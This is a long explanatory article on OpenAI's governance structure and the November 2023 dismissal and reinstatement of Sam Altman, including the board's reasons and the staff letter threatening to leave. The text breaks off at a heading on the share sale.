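# How OpenAI's staff forced the return of Sam Altman in November 2023, and what it shows about employee power

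## Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023, and who could remove whom?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. About 745 of the company's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had voted him out had left the board. Whether the staff restrained the people in control of an AI company or helped one of them escape restraint depends on who held which powers that November, and OpenAI had arranged those powers in an unusual way.

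### The charity and the companies beneath it

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc., which has no shareholders. Under its founding certificate, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's register of charities, its purpose is to fund AI research and technology for the public benefit, and none of its income or assets may benefit a private person. The charity later adopted a more ambitious wording, which *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, quotes from the articles of incorporation: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

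Large models need far more computing power than donations could pay for. In 2019 the charity therefore set up a subsidiary that could take investment and give staff something like equity, but capped what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI announced that its first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and that anything above the cap would go to the charity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining". She wrote in a July 2019 email, which the technology news site GeekWire found among court exhibits, that it was larger than 90% of public companies.

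TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) shows that by 2023 the directors controlled the laboratory through several companies. The nonprofit board governed OpenAI, Inc., a charity that wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC. The management company ran the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, whose operating arm employed the staff. A separate holding company pooled the interests of the charity, the employees and most outside investors, and it owned most of the capped-profit company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

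The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision that draws on both companies' internal documents, attributes control of strategic direction and day-to-day management to OpenAI GP, and through it to the charity, regardless of how much capital others supplied. This arrangement lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose.

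OpenAI's directors had a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary company, the beneficiaries are in practice the shareholders. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) says that under Delaware law, OpenAI's nonprofit directors serve the charity, its mission and the public that the charity exists to benefit. It does not list investors or employees. OpenAI's own Charter, a statement of principles, even declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), pointed out that the directors still had the normal duties of a nonprofit board, and asked what loyalty to the corporation could mean when the corporation puts humanity first. Nobody had settled that question in 2023. The vagueness gave the directors wide latitude but little to cite when others demanded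 that they justify a decision.

### Six directors and four votes

At the start of 2023 the nonprofit board had nine members. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a technology investor; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. By November no one had replaced them. Of the six who remained, three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, in The Economist, describes the three outsiders as Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, a nonprofit.

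The departures shrank the board from nine members to six, which lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever and the three outsiders had exactly four votes. If any one of them had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the 2026 trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, the four voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, partly on the strength of a report by Sutskever that accused him of persistent lying.

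Under the charity's bylaws of January 2016, the directors were its only members, and so its only voters. They elected directors, decided how many there should be, amended the bylaws, and could remove any director with or without cause. They could do all this in writing, without a meeting or prior notice, if as many directors signed as would be needed for a majority at a full meeting. Four of the six directors could therefore remove the other two without telling them beforehand.

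The board could dismiss the chief executive or any other officer at any time. But it had to give every director, including Altman, 48 hours' notice of a special meeting by telephone or email, and it could pass a resolution without a meeting only if every director consented. The bylaws also allowed four directors to use their power as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board first. Those four would then be the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

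The 2016 bylaws may differ from those in force in November 2023. They allowed at most seven directors, and the board later had nine, so the members must have amended at least that clause before 2023. Within days of Altman's dismissal, The Economist still treated the 2016 document as the source of the board's powers.

Only the directors, not investors or employees, could vote to remove a director. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained, and three votes made a majority. The 17 November decision had needed Sutskever's vote, but afterwards the three outside directors could outvote him if he changed his mind, as he soon did. Anyone who wanted different directors had to persuade the sitting ones to resign.

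This legal right to decide is formal control, and the nonprofit board had it over the whole organisation, including who served as chief executive. Effective control is the ability to get one's decision carried out, with or without the legal right to make it. Altman had a great deal of effective control because he ran the business, had negotiated with Microsoft since 2016, and had the people who built the models reporting to him or his executives. For AI governance, a controller is anyone with either kind of control, so OpenAI had at least two, the board and Altman.

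The design was supposed to keep the two in balance through a check, meaning a power to stop or reverse a controller's decision. In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After his return, the philosopher Toby Ord replied in a WIRED article, reposted by the blog Ray's Curation (2023), that it turned out the board could not. The board did fire him, and the dismissal was formally valid for five days, but the directors lacked the means to make it last.

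### Microsoft's money and Microsoft's veto

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, and committed a further $10 billion in January 2023, for a total of about $13 billion. It got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to commercialise it too. Microsoft became the only supplier of cloud computing for training and running OpenAI's models. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI.

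*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that the nonprofit's directors decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that from that point Microsoft's licence would not cover the new technology. On paper, the six directors could therefore deny OpenAI's largest investor access to what might be the company's most valuable technology.

Microsoft had no seat on the board in November 2023, partly by its own choice. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft a right to appoint a director to the charity's board, that Microsoft never used the right, and that the 2023 agreements dropped it. Microsoft did have a say over "Major Decisions", which GeekWire found in an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019. These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

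Major decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, the outside investors in the 2019 partnership, with votes weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, which implies that the others had contributed roughly $180 million together. Microsoft could therefore decide the vote alone, which gave it a veto over major decisions. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said in a deposition that the company had "zero voting rights" in OpenAI, but confirmed that its approval rights still applied to the 2025 restructuring.

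Such a veto is a narrow check on the nonprofit board. Microsoft could block a merger or a conversion but could not impose one. GeekWire's list of decisions subject to the veto does not include the choice of chief executive, and the directors did not consult Microsoft about Altman. Microsoft learned of his dismissal less than an hour before the public did.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that the agreement gave his company rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over OpenAI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). British merger law distinguishes between legal control, de facto control (the practical ability to determine a company's policy) and material influence (the ability to affect that policy without determining it). Microsoft accepted that it had held material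 influence over OpenAI since 2019. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that this influence was strong but fell short of de facto control, partly because OpenAI had by then found other investors and sources of computing power. OpenAI had far fewer alternatives to Microsoft in November 2023.

Microsoft could influence OpenAI without a vote because OpenAI needed its money, and an episode from 2022 shows this better than the contracts do. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president for partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most inside the company that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, regarded the figure as necessary to justify the next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

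### What the staff held

OpenAI's employees had no formal control over anything described so far, but they did hold units that entitled them to a share of future profits up to the cap. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs a vehicle through which staff and investors held their interests, sets out the terms. A quarter of each grant vested, or became the employee's own, on its first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly portions over the next three years. Someone who left after 18 months would keep 37.5% of the grant and forfeit the remainder. Departing employees would also lose their vested units unless they signed a general release of legal claims against the company within 60 days.

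Even vested units were hard to turn into cash. The agreement opens with a warning that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to try. Holders could not transfer their units without the company's consent. In practice, they could sell only through tender offers, in which outside investors buy units from employees. The manager decided when a tender offer took place, at what price, how many units each person could sell and who could take part. In November 2023, a tender offer was pending that valued the company at about $86 billion.

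The manager was OpenAI GP, so the nonprofit board, two steps up, had formal control over the employees' means of cashing out. Altman signed the agreement twice, as chief executive of OpenAI GP and as attorney for the existing members. The outside directors held no equity in the company, and Altman held none directly. This was deliberate. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to have a financial stake, and barred those directors from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rules kept financial interests out of the directors' judgement, but they also meant that the outside directors could take a decision that wiped out the staff's savings without losing any money themselves.

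Although the employees had no votes, they had employee leverage, the influence that staff have because a company cannot work without them. The directors could name a new chief executive in an evening, but they had no way to find several hundred new researchers and engineers who knew how OpenAI trained and ran its models.

A threat gives leverage only if it is credible, meaning that the person who makes it would find it worth carrying out. An engineer 18 months into a grant who quit over the dismissal of a chief executive would have given up nearly two thirds of a possibly very large sum, so a director could reasonably have doubted that the engineer would leave. There is less reason for doubt if another employer offers to make up the loss, and less still if most of the engineer's colleagues are leaving too, because units in an AI company that has lost its staff are not worth staying for.

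## Why did the board dismiss Altman, and what did it tell the staff?

Much of the evidence against Altman came from two of OpenAI's most senior employees, chief scientist Sutskever and Murati, who was chief technology officer by 2023. Staff soon learned that Sutskever had backed the dismissal, but the directors did not tell them that he had written a long memo for the board, or that Murati had supplied much of its contents. The public explanation was a few lines long. Most of the detail behind it came out in Musk's lawsuit, through depositions from 2025 and trial testimony in spring 2026.

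### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had discussed a removal with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported in May 2026. For most of that time he lacked the votes. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, he said he had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after members left the board in 2023.

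Sutskever first talked to Toner about Altman's management, then to D'Angelo and McCauley. He recalled that one of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent a 52-page memo in response. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

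He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. Sutskever said he kept it from Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had still not received in October 2025.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman, and parts of her written review of Altman. She had already raised some of her complaints with Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a September 2022 document in which she told him that "constant panic" over projects and people was producing "chaos and churn". One section of Sutskever's memo dealt with what he called subtle retaliation against her for such feedback.

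The directors were therefore hearing from two executives, but much of the evidence Sutskever gave them came from Murati. He also had some firsthand evidence. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described in The New Yorker a dossier of about 70 pages, which Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request from internal messages, documents and photos. This is very probably the 52-page memo plus other material, because the directors asked for both, and in both lying comes first in the list of what Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of". The memo about Brockman could account for the extra pages, though that is a guess. Farrow and Marantz also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions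 over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Those memos are unlikely to be part of the dossier, because Amodei had left OpenAI years before the directors asked for evidence and had co-founded its rival Anthropic.

### How much of it anyone had checked

Sutskever had verified very little. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he wrote this too without asking Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

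In the memo, Sutskever suggested several colleagues the directors might want to interview. He did not know whether anyone had interviewed them, and could not recall the directors discussing it. Toner testified that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not pulled their personnel files, as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. But the directors had spoken to Murati themselves, and Toner called those conversations a significant factor in the decision. They therefore had Murati's first-hand account of her main allegations as well as Sutskever's summary.

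In 2025 Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed this on directors who were inexperienced "in board matters". He now thought that second-hand knowledge should have been "an invitation for further investigation". But he did not take back the accusations, and he confirmed them again at the trial. By his own account he then held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had little financial reason to damage the company's chief executive.

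The board's hurried investigation left the directors badly placed to defend their conclusion, even if it was right. Within hours, they had to defend it to several hundred employees.

### The directors' grounds

Toner testified that the directors dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A fuller version of her answer, in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, adds his "manipulation of board processes" and the complaints that two members of his management team had brought to the board.

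McCauley was more specific in her deposition, part of which Heath (2026) reproduced in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. A lawyer put six incidents to her one by one, and she agreed that each had played a part in Altman's dismissal. The lawyer chose the incidents, so the list may not be complete.

One of them was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on a podcast, as Fortune (2024) reported. In one account of her later testimony, she saw screenshots on Twitter. In the other, she found out because an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Altman did not tell her in either account. Zilis, who was still a director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). That cannot be literally true, since three of the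 directors ran the company that released ChatGPT. The directors who weren't told were the outside ones, whose job was to supervise those three.

Three of McCauley's six incidents concerned safety reviews. OpenAI had a safety board, separate from the nonprofit board, that reviewed new models before release. McCauley agreed that the directors had been troubled by Altman's assurance that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They were also troubled that he had not told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the review. In the third incident, Altman had said that OpenAI's legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, needed a safety review.

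The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is the strongest of the three, because Murati was a party to the conversation. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when asked under oath whether Altman had been telling her the truth, she answered "no". She had compared Altman's account with that of Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that they were "not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Even so, she called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between the two men, whereas Sutskever had listed the episode in his memo under lying. He had not spoken to Kwon, and in 2025 he still did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model.

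The startup fund, a venture capital fund that carried OpenAI's name and invested in young companies, was not among the six, but Toner considered it important. D'Angelo heard questions about its structure at a dinner with founders and investors, and emailed the board about it. The directors then learned that Altman owned the fund. He had not disclosed this while sitting on the board as an independent director, meaning one without a financial interest in OpenAI. Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), also in The Verge. He said he held it temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. His testimony answers the suspicion that he profited, but doesn't explain why the directors had to discover the arrangement by accident.

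The remaining reasons concern the board itself. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to other firms' language models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. But the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own rival models would disqualify someone, and Quora did not train any. Brockman then offered a different reason for removing D'Angelo. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active supervisor.

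The directors had also been trying to add an expert in AI safety, and had considered researchers such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, mostly proposed people with commercial start-up experience, and contributed significantly to a deadlock. By her account, he had also considered donating several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

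The last of the six incidents began in October 2023, shortly before the dismissal, when Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley also thought Toner should go. McCauley denied having said this. This was serious for a six-member board, because directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's reports of each other's views have to check those reports with each other.

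### Altman's replies

Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman was dishonest. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He told the court he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the directors.

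Any one of the incidents might have been a misunderstanding. Toner anticipated this defence in her 2024 podcast, saying that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" and that this was why the directors had taken so long to act. The dispute is therefore more about whether the incidents form a pattern than about what happened. Four people with different roles and interests said under oath that he had misled or deceived people, which makes it hard to explain all the incidents innocently. The jury did not have to decide this, because Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

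A case like this is also hard to explain in a press release, because the directors could not point to missing money or a forged document. To persuade a sceptical employee, they would have had to go through the incidents one by one, with evidence for each.

### What the staff heard

Four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive on 16 November. Around noon the next day in San Francisco, they told Altman on a video call that he had not been consistently candid and that they would not go into the reasons. By his account, he warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

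In the announcement, the board gave the public and the staff the same reason. It said that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid" in his communications with it, and that it had lost confidence in his ability to lead. Fortune (2023) noted the next day that OpenAI had provided no details. The board also said that Brockman would remain at the company after losing the chairmanship, but he resigned within hours.

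At an all-staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Management later told employees in an internal memo, obtained by Axios, that the board had not acted because of "malfeasance". Management probably meant to reassure people, but the memo also ruled out the most obvious reason for dismissing a successful chief executive without notice, and it gave no other specific reason. Employees now had to believe that Altman had done something that was serious enough to justify his immediate removal but did not count as misconduct.

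On Sunday 19 November the board went slightly further, saying in a statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company and that dismissing him was "the only path" to defending OpenAI's mission. It gave no examples. Murati, still interim chief executive, texted Nadella that she was "not putting" her name on the statement.

The directors also met the executive team. Sutskever recalled the executives arguing that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her reply is defensible if the directors owe their duty to humanity and not to the company, but to employees it meant that a director was prepared to let their workplace disappear for reasons she had not explained.

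According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup".

### Why the directors said so little

The directors withheld the memo and its screenshots, Murati's role, and every incident on McCauley's list. Some secrecy was understandable before the vote, because Altman had formal and informal ways to obstruct a dismissal and Sutskever expected him to use them. That reason no longer applied after the vote, when Altman already knew he had been dismissed.

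Protecting sources is a better explanation for the silence that followed. Many of the screenshots would have immediately identified Murati, who was now running the company. Toner's testimony suggests that the directors were hoping Murati would speak for herself, while Murati was waiting for them to make the case in public. Murati told them she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati was the person who could do that, by telling her team what she had told the board, but found her "totally uninterested" in doing so. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati thought the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been transparent about the dismissal.

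Legal caution may also have kept the board's explanation vague. The directors had accused a well-known executive of dishonesty, largely on unverified evidence, and a detailed accusation would have been easier to sue over. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial.

Inexperience probably explains more. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. If the other directors shared that expectation, they had no reason to prepare a case for the staff beforehand, and no time to do so once the staff turned against them. The directors treated the dismissal as a matter of formal control, which they had, and gave little thought to whether the staff would accept it. Nadella complained that he had received no explanation either.

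### The Q* report

Other explanations circulated in the absence of a clear one. The most dramatic came on 22 November, when Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board, shortly before the dismissal, about a possible breakthrough in a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). The project focused on mathematical and logical reasoning, and its model could reportedly solve problems at the level of a primary school pupil. The report encouraged speculation that the directors had removed Altman because OpenAI had built something dangerous.

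The sworn evidence gives this little support. Q* is not among the six incidents McCauley confirmed or in Toner's summaries of the board's reasons. In December 2023 Toner had already told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. A warning about Q* may still have reached the board, since the lawyers asked about only some of what the directors knew, but nothing in the testimony suggests that it determined how anyone voted.

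Toner's distinction between trust and safety is not clear-cut, however, because half of McCauley's incidents involved safety reviews. The directors complained that they could not believe what Altman told them about those reviews, which would have worried them even if every model had been harmless. Both the claim that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety and the later claim that it was all about a secret breakthrough gave staff a misleadingly simple picture.

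The Q* story cannot have influenced the people who signed the staff letter, because it appeared two days later. On 20 November they had two short statements, as well as Sutskever's defence at the staff meeting and a memo that ruled out malfeasance. They could compare these with their own experience of working for Altman, but not with the screenshots, the safety-review dispute or the history of the startup fund. They also could not ask Murati and Sutskever, the two colleagues who knew the evidence best, to vouch for it, because both signed the letter, Murati first.

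## How did the staff organise, and why did nearly all of them sign?

The staff letter came late in the revolt. Brockman and three researchers resigned on the day of the dismissal, many of their colleagues posted messages of support over the weekend, and the executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. The letter began to circulate in the early hours of Monday 20 November, after those efforts had failed, and by that night nearly the whole company had signed it.

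### From the staff meeting to a new chief executive

The staff met about two hours after the announcement on Friday 17 November. Karen Hao describes the meeting in *Empire of AI*, based on more than 300 interviews, many with current and former OpenAI employees. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that retells her account, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific incident had led to the decision. Sutskever replied that he could not go into details, though Murati could have named several incidents herself.

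The directors had counted on Murati. In Hao's account, they believed that she already ran much of the daily work and that the company could carry on without Altman. When they offered her the post the evening before, she accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft.

Brockman resigned on Friday evening. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, quit the same day in solidarity, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The research firm SemiAnalysis described Pachocki and Sidor as key leaders on GPT-4 and its planned successor. These resignations are better evidence of commitment than anything the rest of the staff did later, because the four men quit two days before Microsoft publicly offered anyone from OpenAI a job.

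On Saturday the staff received the memo from Lightcap, the chief operating officer, that ruled out malfeasance. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* quotes him also ruling out anything to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Employees who worried about safety therefore heard from a senior executive that it had played no part in Altman's firing. McCauley's testimony later contradicted this.

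That night employees declared their support for Altman and Brockman on X (formerly Twitter). SemiAnalysis called it "the night of a hundred hearts" and wrote that most of the staff took part, including Murati. That may be an overstatement, since a hundred people would have been about an eighth of the company. But the posts were public, so anyone at OpenAI could see which colleagues had taken Altman's side.

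Meanwhile Nadella and other investors were trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday Murati told a board member that she planned to bring both men back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting. Altman came to the office that day to negotiate. The directors turned him down, Sutskever told the staff that Altman would not return, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

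Shear had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI, and the directors reportedly chose him because he took its dangers seriously. He promised to hire an independent investigator to examine the dismissal, which would have given the staff some of the facts they were asking for. But the staff didn't know him, and he replaced a chief executive who was working inside the company to bring Altman back. Shortly afterwards, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

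Employees began posting the same sentence on X: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Murati posted it too (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). Altman answered several of the posts with heart emojis.

### The text of the letter

The staff finished the letter quickly. It mentions the "newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", so they must have finalised it after Nadella's announcement. By Monday morning, reporters had copies with about 500 names.

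It is unclear who drafted the letter. Much of it gives the OpenAI executives' account of their private meetings with the directors, so the drafter was probably an executive or someone an executive had briefed. Murati's signature came first. Employees added their names through a shared online document, which reportedly crashed under the load.

The signers accused the directors of endangering the company's work by the way they dismissed Altman and took Brockman off the board. They said the directors had ignored many requests for specific facts, had never provided written evidence, and had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reproduces these accusations. Fung, reporting for CNN, also quoted the signers' charge that the directors were "negotiating in bad faith" with the executives. The signers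 quoted back Toner's remark that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Almost anyone at OpenAI could fairly complain about the lack of evidence, except the two most prominent signers, Sutskever and Murati. Both had given the directors written evidence, yet they signed a letter complaining that nobody had seen any. The signers criticised how the directors had acted, without saying that the accusations against Altman were false, so someone who privately believed he had lied could agree with nearly all of the letter.

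The staff demanded that all the directors resign, that the board appoint two new "lead independent directors", and that Altman and Brockman return. For the new directors, they suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director.

The threat was less definite than the headlines suggested. Signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes a firmer statement two sentences later in the letter: "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". But the letter set no date and nobody had to attach a resignation, so an employee could sign on Monday, stay at OpenAI whatever happened, and cite the word "may" in their defence.

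### Counting the signatures

News reports from 20 November give at least seven different totals for the signatures, mainly because the document stayed open all day and reporters saw it at different times. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500, in addition to Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap. Zahn's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (2023), for ABC News, reported nearly 600. AllSides' *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023) gave 667, and Engadget had more than 700 by 2:33 p.m. New York time.

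Lists with the signers' names leaked at 505, 667 and 702 signatures. Later totals have no published list. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725, and Maginative reported 737. The highest figure, 747 by the end of Monday, appeared in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, which reprinted a Financial Times report. Many later accounts use 745. Either figure is 97% of a workforce of roughly 770, which leaves about 25 people who did not sign.

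Even after most of the staff had signed, the directors were still prepared on Monday evening to find out whether employees would really quit, according to a person The Irish Times described as having direct knowledge of the talks. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote to the staff that night about "intense discussions" and asked them to be patient. The company announced Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time. Brockman posted a photo of himself with smiling colleagues, captioned "We are so back", and the staff held a party.

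### Why Sutskever and Murati changed sides

Sutskever defended the dismissal on Friday, then on Monday signed a letter demanding his own resignation as a director. He wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", but did not say that he would leave the board.

At the 2026 trial he explained that he had feared the instability after the dismissal would destroy OpenAI. Fortune (2026) also reported him as saying that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, the American football term for a desperate long pass. Piedmont Exedra applied the phrase to his reversal, but some other summaries of his testimony applied it to the dismissal, so it is weak evidence of why he signed.

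Staff had also pushed Sutskever to change his position over the weekend, The Irish Times reported. In his 2025 deposition, he described a proposal, made on the Saturday or Sunday, for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic and for Anthropic's leaders to take over. He was "very unhappy" about it and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost immediately, and Sutskever did not give them as a reason for signing, but they showed him how differently his fellow directors saw OpenAI's future. He could no longer outvote them, and publicly changing his position was one of the few ways he could still influence the outcome.

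He denied worrying about his equity that weekend. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth, which makes the denial hard to assess.

Murati gave her own account at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a report in Chinese, reports that she felt she had to act quickly once she realised the decision could be catastrophic for the company. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that she thought OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement. She also said she had been clear at each moment about what she needed to do.

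Toner remembered Murati as waiting to see who would win. The dates support Murati's account for most of the weekend. Before anyone could know who would win, she had publicly backed Altman, by Saturday night, and told a director on Sunday that she would rehire him. Toner's version fits Thursday and Friday better, when Murati took Altman's job and appeared before the staff without defending or disowning the decision.

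Neither of them withdrew the criticisms. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. The two people who knew the case against Altman best evidently believed both that he had misled his colleagues and that the company needed him back. A fuller explanation from the directors might therefore have slowed the revolt, but it probably would not have stopped it on its own.

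### Loyalty and anger

Some employees admired Altman and Brockman. An employee who posts as chelseavoss (2023) wrote on 21 November, "I feel safe expressing myself to leadership", and chose "to continue building with these excellent leaders". Altman had also helped choose the people who now supported him. He said in a 2023 podcast interview that he still approved every hire. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of employees joined after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, often from product, sales and marketing jobs. They had joined a fast-growing business under Altman and had little experience of the research charity that the directors were supposed to protect.

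Loyalty does not explain every signature. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. Even an early signer could lack lasting trust in Altman. Todor Markov, a researcher, was among the first 505 to sign, but by 2025 he had moved to Anthropic and, in a court declaration, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the company's exit agreements (Fortune, 2025). Markov's opinion may have changed after he signed, because the dispute over those agreements became public only in 2024.

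The letter is better evidence of anger at the directors than of affection for Altman. In most of it, the signers criticised the directors' competence, their silence and their treatment of Murati. Anger was also easier to share than loyalty, because it required no opinion of Altman. An employee who had never met him could still wonder how safe anyone's job was under directors who dismissed a successful chief executive overnight and would not explain why.

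### The share sale

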